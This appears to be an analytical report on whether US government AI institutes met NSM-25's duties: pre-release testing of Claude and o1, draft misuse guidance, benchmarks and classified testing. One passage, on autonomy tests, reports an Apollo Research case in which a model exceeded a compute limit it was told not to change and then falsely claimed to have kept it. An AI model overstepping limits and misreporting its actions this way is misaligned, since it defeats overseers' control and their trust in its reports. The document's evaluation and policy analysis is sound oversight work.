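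On MLAgentBench, US AISI's test of improving machine-learning models, o1 averaged 48%, almost level with the upgraded Claude and o1-preview. The technical report describes nine tasks, but its detailed results and published averages cover only eight. Based on the best of each model's ten attempts at each task, o1 scored 81%, o1-preview 78% and the upgraded Claude 73%. The uncertainty is large enough to account for these gaps.

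Some results also changed greatly between the two joint tests. The June Claude scored 47% on speeding up a language model in the first test and 3% in the second. o1 scored 41% on this task, but the June Claude's scores suggest that such a result can depend heavily on the set-up.

### Biology results

US AISI gave o1 the same five sets of LAB-Bench questions on practical laboratory research that it had given Claude. Without extra tools, o1 scored below PhD-level experts on every set except reading tables, where it scored about the same. With bioinformatics software, it came close to the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but its score on cloning changed little.

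US AISI then rescored the cloning questions by having o1 answer each one 20 times and taking the most common answer, which raised o1's score to about the experts' level. There were only 33 cloning questions, so each was worth about three percentage points. The experts' scores did not come from pooling 20 answers, so this result shows what a patient user could get from the model more than expert skill.

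US AISI also followed up on its earlier warning about multiple-choice questions. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply its own answer. o1 and most of the reference models generally did worse on the rewritten versions. On questions that asked how many fragments result from cutting a piece of DNA, o1 and several others did about as well in both formats.

The rewritten questions showed that multiple choice had inflated the models' scores. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 for a length of 379, so the drop in scores under strict grading may overstate the difference in the models' understanding.

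UK AISI again withheld its biology findings. US AISI said it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risks, because it had no laboratory studies of people using the model and too few good tests.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1 with its safety measures in place and, for some tests, also a version without them. Its results make it less likely that the institutes missed a large jump in hacking ability because they were given an early version. On more than a hundred hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, the near-final o1 solved 46% at high-school level and 13% at both college and professional level. o1-preview did somewhat better at every level, largely because it followed instructions better, according to OpenAI. US AISI had found o1 ahead of o1-preview on Cybench, so which model did better depended on the challenges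 and the set-up. OpenAI rated o1's cyber risk as low.

OpenAI rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as medium, and its tests measured that risk more directly than US AISI's questions about ordinary laboratory work did. OpenAI had biologists compare the model's answers on creating biological threats with answers by experts. In 75% of comparisons, the biologists judged the answers from the version without safety measures more accurate than the experts' answers. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not give non-experts the necessary laboratory skills. US AISI's finding that o1 was generally comparable to the other models on LAB-Bench neither confirms nor contradicts this, because LAB-Bench has no questions about weapons.

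Neither joint test covered nuclear weapons. OpenAI ran its own tests in this area without classified information and judged that the released version of o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department.

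## Was the goal of testing two models met?

US AISI almost certainly met the goal of testing two frontier models before their release, and did so ahead of the 22 April 2025 deadline. It is less clear whether it met the goal under Biden or under Trump. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not count, because testing finished before Biden signed NSM-25. If it does count, US AISI had tested two models by 5 December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. If it does not, the second model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

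The evidence that US AISI met the rest of the clause is weaker. The published tests covered some of the listed dangers only indirectly, and nothing public shows that US AISI reported its findings to the National Security Advisor.

### At least two frontier models, before release

Under Section 3.3(e)(i), US AISI had to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models. The upgraded Claude and o1 both fit NSM-25's definition of a frontier model, and both companies gave access voluntarily. Preliminary testing does not have to be thorough, so the limits on the institutes' time and money do not disqualify either test.

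It makes sense to treat the upgraded Claude and o1 as models in their own right, although earlier versions of both were already public. The institutes tested those versions separately, as reference models, and o1 solved hacking challenges that o1-preview could not.

The version of o1 that the institutes tested also differed from the one OpenAI released. This is a weakness of the test but not a good reason to exclude it. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so counting only tests of the final version would exclude most pre-release tests.

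### Why the Llama 3.1 exercise does not count

US AISI also tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, but this test does not count toward the two-model goal, which covers only tests before release. Meta had released the model and published its weights in July. The test does fit the general role that section 3.3(c) of NSM-25 gives US AISI, which includes testing models both before and after release.

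The exercise would have been a poor fit for this goal even if Llama had been unreleased. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a proof of concept for the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and a test in fourteen languages. None of these measures a danger listed in NSM-25. The network acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but its aim was to learn how to test jointly.

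The exercise showed how much a model's score can depend on who tests it. The three institutes' first results on the mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes compared code and found that their programs extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American institute's 96.4% and the British institute's 94.8%.

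On reading comprehension, Llama scored 82.7 in US AISI's test and 73.3 in UK AISI's. US AISI had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining the instructions. Many of the gaps between models in the joint tests of Claude and o1 were smaller than this 9.4-point difference, which is a good reason not to compare one institute's scores with the other's.

### Does a test finished before the memorandum count?

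US AISI had to act within "180 days of the date of this memorandum". The best argument for counting the upgraded Claude is that this wording sets a latest date but no earliest one. The purpose was to find out whether new models had dangerous abilities before the public could use them, and the government had done that for Claude. Anthropic released the model only two days before Biden signed the memorandum, and the institutes published their report 26 days after he signed. It would be odd to exclude the tests because US AISI did them early.

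White House officials were finishing the memorandum at about the time US AISI was testing Claude. They may have had this test in mind when they set the goal at two models, although nothing public shows that they did.

The first argument against counting tests done before the memorandum is that "shall pursue" is an instruction, and an agency cannot carry out an instruction before it is given. The drafters used different wording when they wanted existing work to continue. Under section 3.3(f)(iv), for example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency "shall continue to fulfill" its responsibilities.

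The clause also required US AISI, when it tested a model, to send feedback to the National Security Advisor. The most natural reading is that this feedback was due before the model's release. Claude was already public when Biden signed the memorandum, so counting it toward the goal means counting a test to which this duty could not have applied.

Under the looser reading, which fits the purpose, US AISI met the goal on day 42, more than four months early. Under the stricter reading, which fits the text better, it had tested only one model by the transition, as far as the public record shows, and still had to test another by 22 April.

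### Looking for another model

Developers often name outside testers in a new model's system card. The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI reported about testing by US AISI for their main releases between the transition and the deadline.

| Model | Release | Day | US AISI's role before release | Other outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 99 | Not mentioned | Gray Swan |
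| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 123 | Tested | UK AISI |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 126 | Not mentioned in the account of outside tests | Apollo Research, METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 174 | Given access | UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs |

"Given access" means OpenAI let US AISI use the models for testing but did not report what the institute did with them. "Not mentioned" is evidence, but not proof, that there was no test, because a company may not name every tester.

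The clearest evidence for another test is in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, where Anthropic reports that US AISI and UK AISI both tested the model before release under their voluntary agreements with the company. Anthropic gives no dates, but the model's training data runs to November 2024, so the testing almost certainly happened after Biden signed the memorandum in October. Some of it may have happened before Trump took office.

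Claude 3.7 also qualifies as a frontier model. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, it solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

US AISI does not appear to have published any results for Claude 3.7, so the evidence that it tested the model comes only from Anthropic. That is enough for the two-model goal, since the clause does not require publication and Anthropic would have had little to gain from inventing a government test that the government could easily deny.

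OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, six days before the deadline. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) states that it gave US AISI early access to evaluate the models' cyber and biological capabilities. The card summarises findings by METR and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but gives no US AISI findings alongside them.

OpenAI later came closer to confirming a test. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, asked companies whether they had commissioned independent tests of a model before release. OpenAI answered yes for o3 and included US AISI in its list, but again described US AISI's role as having access to conduct evaluations.

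OpenAI's other answers to the Future of Life Institute may explain why the results are missing. Findings from tests before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval to be published, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards. It did not say whether the same terms applied to a government agency. US AISI probably tested o3 and o4-mini, but the public record shows only that it had access to them.

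**o3-mini**, a smaller reasoning model, came out eleven days after the transition. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) names one red-teaming organisation, Gray Swan, and does not mention US AISI. o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated as a medium risk for autonomy. It solved 21% of professional-level hacking challenges in OpenAI's tests, compared with 13% for o1, although OpenAI updated a few of the challenges between the two tests.

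If US AISI did not test o3-mini, a model that may have been better at hacking than o1 reached the public without a government test. NSM-25 allowed this because its goal was to test two models, not every important one.

A test of GPT-4.5 might not have counted toward the goal. OpenAI (2025) described it as "not a frontier model" because it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. NSM-25's definition of a frontier model is loose enough that US AISI could have disagreed.

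In February, OpenAI also launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it runs on an early version of o3 and was the first model the company rated as a medium risk for cybersecurity. In its account of red-teaming, OpenAI mentions outside groups but does not name them. Paying customers were therefore using a version of o3 two months before OpenAI launched the model under that name, which makes it less clear what counts as testing o3 "before release".

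**Other developers.** It is unclear whether US AISI tested any of Google's Gemini models before release in these months. The agreements NIST announced in August 2024 were only with Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing the model its answers covered.

These gaps do not affect the count. Even without the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI had tested two models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 24 February 2025, 57 days before the deadline. The two-model goal was therefore met on time. It was "done before the transition" if the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test counts and "done later" if it does not.

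A very strict reader might also exclude o1, because the institutes may have started testing it before 24 October. Whether the goal was met would then depend on Claude 3.7, the two OpenAI models from April, and whether US AISI used the access OpenAI gave it.

### The dangers that the tests had to cover

The clause also lists what the tests "shall assess". The table compares the list with the two published reports.

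| Danger in NSM-25 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding offensive cyber operations | Covered: hacking challenges and expert probing | Covered: hacking challenges, with help from NSA and CISA experts |
| Speeding up biological weapons development | Indirect: questions on ordinary laboratory research | Indirect: the same kind of questions, some rewritten |
| Speeding up chemical weapons development | No published test | No published test |
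| Carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously | Partial: agents attacked practice systems when told to | Partial: the same |
| Automating the development and deployment of other dangerous models | Partial: agents did general software and machine-learning tasks | Partial: the same |
| Other risks that US AISI identified | Safeguards against misuse | No published test |

Cyber is the only listed danger that both reports covered directly. UK AISI's unpublished biology findings may reveal more about weapons than US AISI's laboratory questions do, but they would not show what US AISI assessed.

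The missing chemical tests are not a breach, because the clause refers to "biological and/or chemical weapons", so US AISI could test for biological risks and leave out chemical ones. The lack of chemical tests is still a gap in its wider work, since section 3.3(c) made it the lead agency for unclassified tests of chemical weapons risk.

Later tests may have partly filled the gap. Anthropic reports that US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.7 across the areas in the company's safety policy, which are cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it does not say which institute tested which areas. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI lists chemical evaluations under UK AISI's work but not under US AISI's.

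Autonomous malicious behaviour is harder to judge, partly because the phrase is vague. The clause concerns what a model can do, so a test does not have to show that the model would misbehave unprompted. In the hacking challenges, agents broke into practice systems without a person choosing each step, which is some evidence of this ability. But most of the challenges were self-contained puzzles, whereas a real attacker has to find a way through a whole network.

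Two tests by other organisations show what a more direct assessment might look like. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 specialised attack software and five attempts at each of three simulated networks. In two of them, the model stole all the target data at least once, and it moved through networks of up to 48 machines. Anthropic cautioned that the software handled many low-level steps and did not yet work outside these scenarios.

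Apollo Research tested for disobedience instead. In one of its tests that OpenAI describes, a model had 100 credits of computing power for a job that needed more, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and later claimed to have stayed within the original one. The US AISI reports on Claude and o1 contain no test of this kind.

The software tests have a similar limit. The clause covers models that could automate the creation and deployment of other *dangerous* models, while the institutes measured general skill at programming and machine learning. This was a sensible substitute, because building harmless and harmful models takes much of the same skill, and asking an agent to build a dangerous one would create its own risks. But the tests did not check whether an agent could build a dangerous model, and they provide little evidence about deployment.

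US AISI assessed most of the list in some form, and the clause does not specify how thorough an assessment must be. This part can fairly be called met for cyber and only partly met for biological weapons, autonomy and AI development.

### Feedback to developers and the government

US AISI owed feedback on risks and possible fixes to the developer, the National Security Advisor and, where appropriate, other agencies.

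Anthropic and OpenAI both received their test results before releasing the upgraded Claude and o1. For Claude 3.7, Anthropic says it also used the institutes' analysis to help decide what level of precautions the model needed. It chose ASL-2, the same level as before, but warned that its next model might well need the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic's account is better evidence that the testing mattered than anything in the two published reports, although the company does not say whether the analysis changed its decision.

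There is less evidence about fixes. NIST's summaries of the Claude and o1 tests list no specific fixes, though the Claude summary describes the work on safeguards as a way to inform how developers can better protect their systems. US AISI may have suggested fixes privately, or may have found no risk serious enough to need one.

Experts from four other agencies helped with the o1 testing, so those agencies saw at least part of the work. They may not have received the results, but an agency whose staff had reviewed the tests would have known something about how the model performed.

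There is no public record of feedback to the National Security Advisor on any of these models. NIST mentions neither the Advisor nor NSM-25 in its summary of the o1 test. If the duty applied before release, US AISI should have reported on o1 to Jake Sullivan by 5 December 2024, and on Claude 3.7 to his successor by 24 February 2025. Such a report would normally stay inside the government, so its absence from the public record is only weak evidence that US AISI never sent one.

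## The guidance, benchmarks and report owed by the US AI Safety Institute

Besides testing models, US AISI had to produce guidance for developers and benchmarks for general abilities, both by 22 April 2025, and a report to the President by 21 July. It made the most progress on the guidance, publishing a second draft five days before Biden left office, but it does not seem to have published a final version before Trump rescinded NSM-25.

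### Two drafts of the guidance for developers

US AISI began work on the guidance, NIST AI 800-1, before NSM-25. The institute published the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The draft was 27 pages long and gave seven approaches to reducing misuse, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. MeriTalk traced the work to Executive Order 14110, which had given the institute nine months to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. The first draft came out just inside that period.

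The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on 15 January 2025, 83 days after NSM-25 was issued. It cites three legal bases: the National AI Initiative Act, Executive Order 14110 and NSM-25. A footnote quotes section 3.3(e)(ii) of NSM-25, which orders the guidance, so US AISI was clearly working on this task. The official request for comments, which FR Tracker reproduces, ties the draft to the executive order. Of the three bases, only that order was revoked when Trump took office.

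US AISI had received comments on the first draft from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse. It also adapted the advice for developers of open models, which anyone can download, and wrote new advice for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

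Regardless of who was president, US AISI would have had to work much faster than before to meet the deadline. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, which left 38 days to issue a final version. The institute had taken 128 days to get from the end of the first round of comments to the second draft, though a final version might have needed fewer changes.

### What the second draft recommends

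The guidelines are voluntary. They apply to dual-use foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

US AISI sets seven objectives, with suggested practices under each and examples of the records a developer could keep. Developers can use other practices if they explain why those work at least as well.

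The process of identifying and planning for risks starts before training. The developer predicts what the new model will be able to do by studying "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with and the harm that could result. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a foreign state would make different use of a model that finds software flaws.

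For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger that the model adds to what people could already do with other tools. A model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little, however alarming the subject. The developer then decides which safeguards each dangerous ability would need, and budgets time and money for them.

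Someone who steals a model's weights can bypass the safeguards around it, so US AISI recommends limiting staff access to the weights or requiring two people to approve access. If theft would make a model unsafe, the company should sufficiently reduce the risk of theft before developing it. If that risk later rises, the company should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

Developers can start with cheap automated tests. If those show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, more expensive tests may be unnecessary. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer should use more precise tests. Testers should try to get the model's best performance by changing prompts, software or the model itself, and then allow for the extra effort a determined attacker might make.

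Testing the safeguards is a separate job for a red team. US AISI recommends choosing testers who are independent of the developer and giving them at least as much information as an attacker would have. If they have less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or an easier task.

**Deciding on release.** The developer assesses the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If it cannot manage that risk, it should consider changing or delaying the release. US AISI also suggests a "margin of safety", because people will find new ways to misuse a model after it comes out. The main text sets no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, so each company judges the risk against its own tolerance.

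After release, developers should watch for misuse, plan their response and promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith. They should also publish regular reports on their tests and safeguards, for example with each major version.

The appendix on measurement classifies tests by how closely they resemble real misuse. An authorised attack on a working computer system resembles it very closely. Safe substitutes, such as helping someone make a harmless biological agent that is similar to a dangerous one, resemble it less. Some tests are useful because they are much easier than real misuse. For example, a model that cannot find a flaw in a few lines of code is unlikely to break into a company's computer systems.

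By this classification, the hacking scores from the joint tests of Claude and o1 are mainly useful for comparing models. US AISI's own example of a test that measures relative performance is a comparison of two models on hacking challenges. US AISI also describes "uplift studies", which measure what a person and an AI system can do together by having people attempt a task with a model's help. It considers these studies the only way to get a directly meaningful result when a task can't be neatly divided between person and machine.

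### The five topics in the memorandum

NSM-25 lists five topics that the guidance had to include. The second draft covers four of them well and one in part.

| Topic in NSM-25 | What the second draft offers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring abilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks | A section on testing, plus appendices on measurement, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse | Covered |
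| Societal risks, such as harassment or impersonation | Sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent, as examples of misuse | Partly covered |
| Measures to prevent misuse | A section on safeguards and a table of six kinds of measure | Covered |
| Testing whether those measures work | Nine recommendations on red-teaming safeguards | Covered |
| Managing risk throughout a model's life | Seven objectives, from before training to after release | Covered |

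The six kinds of preventive measure are better training, detecting and blocking misuse, limiting access, releasing a model in stages, working with others on real-world protections and, if nothing else is enough, stopping development. Better training includes filtering biological data out of the training material. Real-world protections include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop an attacker whom the model has already helped.

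The draft partly covers **societal risks** because it addresses sexual images made without consent, which are a form of harassment and can involve impersonation. But it has separate appendices for chemical, biological and cyber risks and none for societal ones. Its scope is also narrower than the memorandum's. NSM-25 called for guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness", while NIST AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. For other risks, US AISI refers developers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a companion document on generative AI. Both predate NSM-25, which called for new guidance building on earlier guidelines.

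US AISI goes into more detail on **chemical and biological risks**. It suggests that developers separate states from other attackers and consider three examples of non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some money, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can then compare these attackers by their laboratory experience, time, access to materials and skill in using AI.

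This advice depends on information that most companies do not have. A developer can measure its model's knowledge of biology, but US AISI acknowledges that government agencies hold sensitive information about real attackers and past incidents, and it expects the agencies to supply suitable threat profiles. Public guidance could therefore provide only part of what developers need. US AISI also calls the appendix's recommendations "initial considerations" and says in a footnote that some of the appendix's section numbers may not match the main text.

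US AISI describes safeguards as often brittle and says few techniques can show whether they would hold up in real conditions. Its recommendations on testing safeguards cover the topic that NSM-25 set, but a developer who followed all of them could still be unsure whether its safeguards worked.

### No final version

The consultation continued under Trump. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is dated 15 March, the day the consultation closed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also addressed its comments to US AISI that month (CDT, 2025). In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy praised the guidance as structured and pragmatic, and welcomed changes in line with its earlier suggestions, including more detail on timelines.

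No final version appears to have followed. NIST's web page *Guidelines* (2024) still listed the document as a second public draft in March 2026, but this is weak evidence because nobody had updated the page since January 2025, and it still carried a request for comments a year after they were due.

NIST's list of news from CAISI is a better source. CAISI replaced US AISI in June 2025. In June 2026, the month Trump rescinded NSM-25, the list included an evaluation from that April, so it was still being updated. It had an entry for the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 but none for a final version. By then CAISI had also published documents numbered 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4.

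NIST has finalized other drafts. On the day it released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, it issued final versions of three documents it had published as drafts earlier that year, Akin Gump reported.

The second draft could arguably count as the guidance that NSM-25 required, which would mean the task was "done before the transition". The draft was public, nearly complete in its coverage and 97 days early. The final guidance was always going to be voluntary too, so a developer could follow the draft just as easily.

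The stronger argument is that the draft does not count as issued guidance. The memorandum told US AISI to "issue" guidance, but the institute presented this text as a draft for comment and described parts of it as provisional. NIST also distinguishes drafts from final versions. The guidance is therefore best labelled "drafted only". Its draft status also affects other agencies, because their duty to adopt the chemical and biological guidance began only once US AISI had published it.

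Government guidance on related subjects appeared after NSM-25 had ended. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The following month, NIST asked for comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order told agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The draft covers how much a model helps a person, a question US AISI had raised in its appendix on measurement 22 months earlier.

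### Benchmarks for general abilities

The second task was to "develop or recommend" benchmarks "or other methods" for assessing a model's general abilities, which can matter for security even when a test has nothing to do with weapons. The subjects were science, mathematics, writing code and general reasoning, and US AISI could add others. Under this wording, recommending existing tests would have been enough.

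The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 came closest to recommending benchmarks by the deadline. Its appendix on measurement mentions two public benchmarks, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), but US AISI mentions them only as examples of question-and-answer tests. A disclaimer at the front of the draft states that naming materials does not mean recommending or endorsing any product or service.

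US AISI had also used public benchmarks in the joint tests of Claude and o1 and in the Llama exercise. On a generous reading, publishing how it ran these tests would count as developing "other methods", and the task would be "done before the transition".

This reading of the clause is too broad, because describing how one test worked does not provide a method for assessing AI systems in general. The general reasoning tests in the joint reports also came from UK AISI, and the mathematics problems in the Llama exercise were probably too easy. The material was a reasonable start, but nobody presented it as the finished result.

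A more direct attempt came on 30 January 2026, 283 days after the deadline. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called NIST AI 800-2, in which CAISI set out practices for testing language models and agents with benchmarks that a computer can run and score. The draft has three parts:

- defining what a test is for and choosing benchmarks;
- setting up and running the test;
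- analysing and reporting the results.

CAISI wrote the document mainly for technical staff at companies and other organisations that test AI systems. CAISI considered automated benchmarks especially useful when testers are short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledged they cannot serve every purpose. It asked for comments on when other kinds of test would be better.

NIST AI 800-2 fits the task only loosely. Its advice on choosing and running benchmarks can count as a method for assessing general abilities, but NIST's announcement mentions none of the four subjects that NSM-25 lists. The announcement does not mention NSM-25 either, although the memorandum was still in force, so there is no sign that CAISI wrote the draft to carry out this task.

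Comments on the draft of NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, 66 days before Trump rescinded the memorandum. One of them, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presented researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. By July, a guide from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, referred readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more on testing agents.

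CAISI had helped shape the network's views. According to NIST (2026), CAISI hosted network members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated testing, and the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, came out in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* describes it as a publication on making benchmark results statistically sounder. In it, CAISI and another NIST laboratory argue that testers should state which statistical model they use to analyse their scores, meaning their assumptions about why scores vary, for example because some questions are harder than others. The document helps testers judge whether one AI model is really better than another, but it does not explain how to test a model's ability in science or mathematics.

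NIST was also working on AI testing more broadly. In 2025 it published an outline for a possible international standard on testing and evaluating AI systems, with comments due by 12 September, almost five months after the memorandum's deadline. NIST intended the standard as a general framework to help people design tests for their own systems. In August 2026, after Trump had rescinded the memorandum, NIST released another draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

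Actual benchmarks came later still, in July 2026, when NIST launched a programme that grades models on test data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that the programme would begin with models that process both images and text.

The institute and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced a partnership in February 2025, before the deadline. But Scale AI did not publish the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, until October 2026. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains.

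DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

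DualChem is a benchmark for part of one subject on the memorandum's list, and it came out four months after the memorandum ended, so it cannot show that the institute completed the task. It does show that the institute had started a partnership early enough that it could have produced benchmarks.

"Drafted only" is the best label for the benchmark task, mainly because of NIST AI 800-2. A stricter reader could choose "no public record", since no document recommends benchmarks for the four subjects, but that seems too harsh because the clause also accepts "other methods". Under either label, the institute missed the deadline of 22 April 2025.

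### The report to the President

Under the White House text, the report has three parts: the findings of safety assessments, whether any fixes were needed and how well they worked, and whether the testing methods were adequate.

The first part of the report could have included much that the public doesn't know. US AISI had published results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it also tested. The report would also have had to summarise assessments that others, including other agencies, had shared with the institute. The Energy Department had to send the President a parallel report on nuclear tests.

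The second part was supposed to give the President US AISI's judgement on whether Anthropic needed to fix the weak safeguards found in the joint test of Claude, along with an assessment of any fix. US AISI has not published such a judgement, and the published test results don't include one.

The third part would have been the easiest to write, because US AISI had already described the limits of its methods in its reports on Claude and o1. It had also said in NIST AI 800-1 that good test results may not carry over to the real world.

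The institute therefore had enough material for a first report, even if a short one. It had become CAISI by the due date, but it was still required to submit the report.

NIST's list of CAISI news from June 2026 includes test results, drafts and agreements with other organisations, but has no entry for a report to the President. None of NIST's announcements of the drafts described above confirms that CAISI sent one. This is only weak evidence that the report does not exist, because it was an internal document that nobody had to publish or announce, so the label is "no public record".

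## Classified cyber and nuclear testing

The agencies that NSM-25 put in charge of classified tests had to coordinate with US AISI. On 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum, US AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which could handle this coordination.

### The TRAINS taskforce

US AISI chaired TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from:

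- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The ten laboratories include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and engineer American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists all ten.

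NIST expected TRAINS members to work together on new tests and benchmarks, national security risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which section 3.3 did not tell agencies to test for. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent a research psychologist, Jessica Baweja, and the head of its work on generative AI (PNNL, 2024). In December 2024, Baweja described TRAINS as a chance for experts to evaluate models before companies deploy them. She was describing what the group could do, not tests it had already run.

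In its announcement, NIST presented TRAINS as putting the memorandum's approach to AI safety into practice. NSM-25 did not order such a body. It told the NSA to coordinate with US AISI and told the Energy Department to coordinate closely with both. A standing group is a sensible way to do this, and all the agencies whose experts helped with the o1 test belonged to it. TRAINS therefore supported several tasks but completed none of them, since taking part in the group does not in itself give an agency a way to test models.

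The taskforce's future was uncertain when it began, as Trump had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about what would happen to US AISI and other AI policies. TRAINS survived the presidential transition and the institute's renaming. In May 2026 NIST updated its announcement to say that TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. How much it had grown depends on how the original members are counted. They came from five departments, including Commerce, but the total is higher if bodies such as the NSA and CISA count separately. The update does not mention any completed tests.

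### The duty to share results within 30 days

The duty in section 3.3(f)(i) to send test results to US AISI applied from the day Biden signed the memorandum, and each test had its own deadline. The clause also covers tests that an agency only pays for, so a department could not avoid it by hiring a contractor.

NNSA planned to run its pilot project testing Anthropic's Claude models until the end of February 2025. If the project finished on 28 February, its results were due at US AISI by 30 March under the clause. The clause is less clear about tests finished before 24 October 2024, and an agency could reasonably have read it as covering only later ones.

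Agencies had to share results in a way "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". NNSA could therefore have complied fully by giving US AISI a short summary of its general conclusions and withholding the details from anyone without the right clearance.

There is little evidence of whether agencies complied. Any test they ran jointly with US AISI through TRAINS would have met the duty almost automatically. For tests an agency ran alone, neither NIST's updated announcement nor Anthropic's account of the NNSA work mentions results going to the institute, but there was little reason for either to do so, so the omission is weak evidence. The label is "no public record". The duty lapsed with the rest of NSM-25 in June 2026.

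### The National Security Agency's cyber tests

By 21 February 2025, the memorandum required the NSA to be able to carry out "rapid systematic classified testing" of whether AI models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats.

The joint tests of Claude and o1 relied mostly on self-contained hacking puzzles. Classified tests could also assess whether a model would save an attacker time in practice. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so its staff know which techniques succeed against real defences and which steps take a skilled person longest.

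The NSA has not said publicly whether it built this capability. The memorandum assigned the work to the agency's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The centre's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes a different job, protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. It defines AI security as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The centre finds weaknesses in AI systems, works with companies and promotes good practice. The page does not mention classified tests of a model's ability to attack others, but the NSA might leave such work off a public page.

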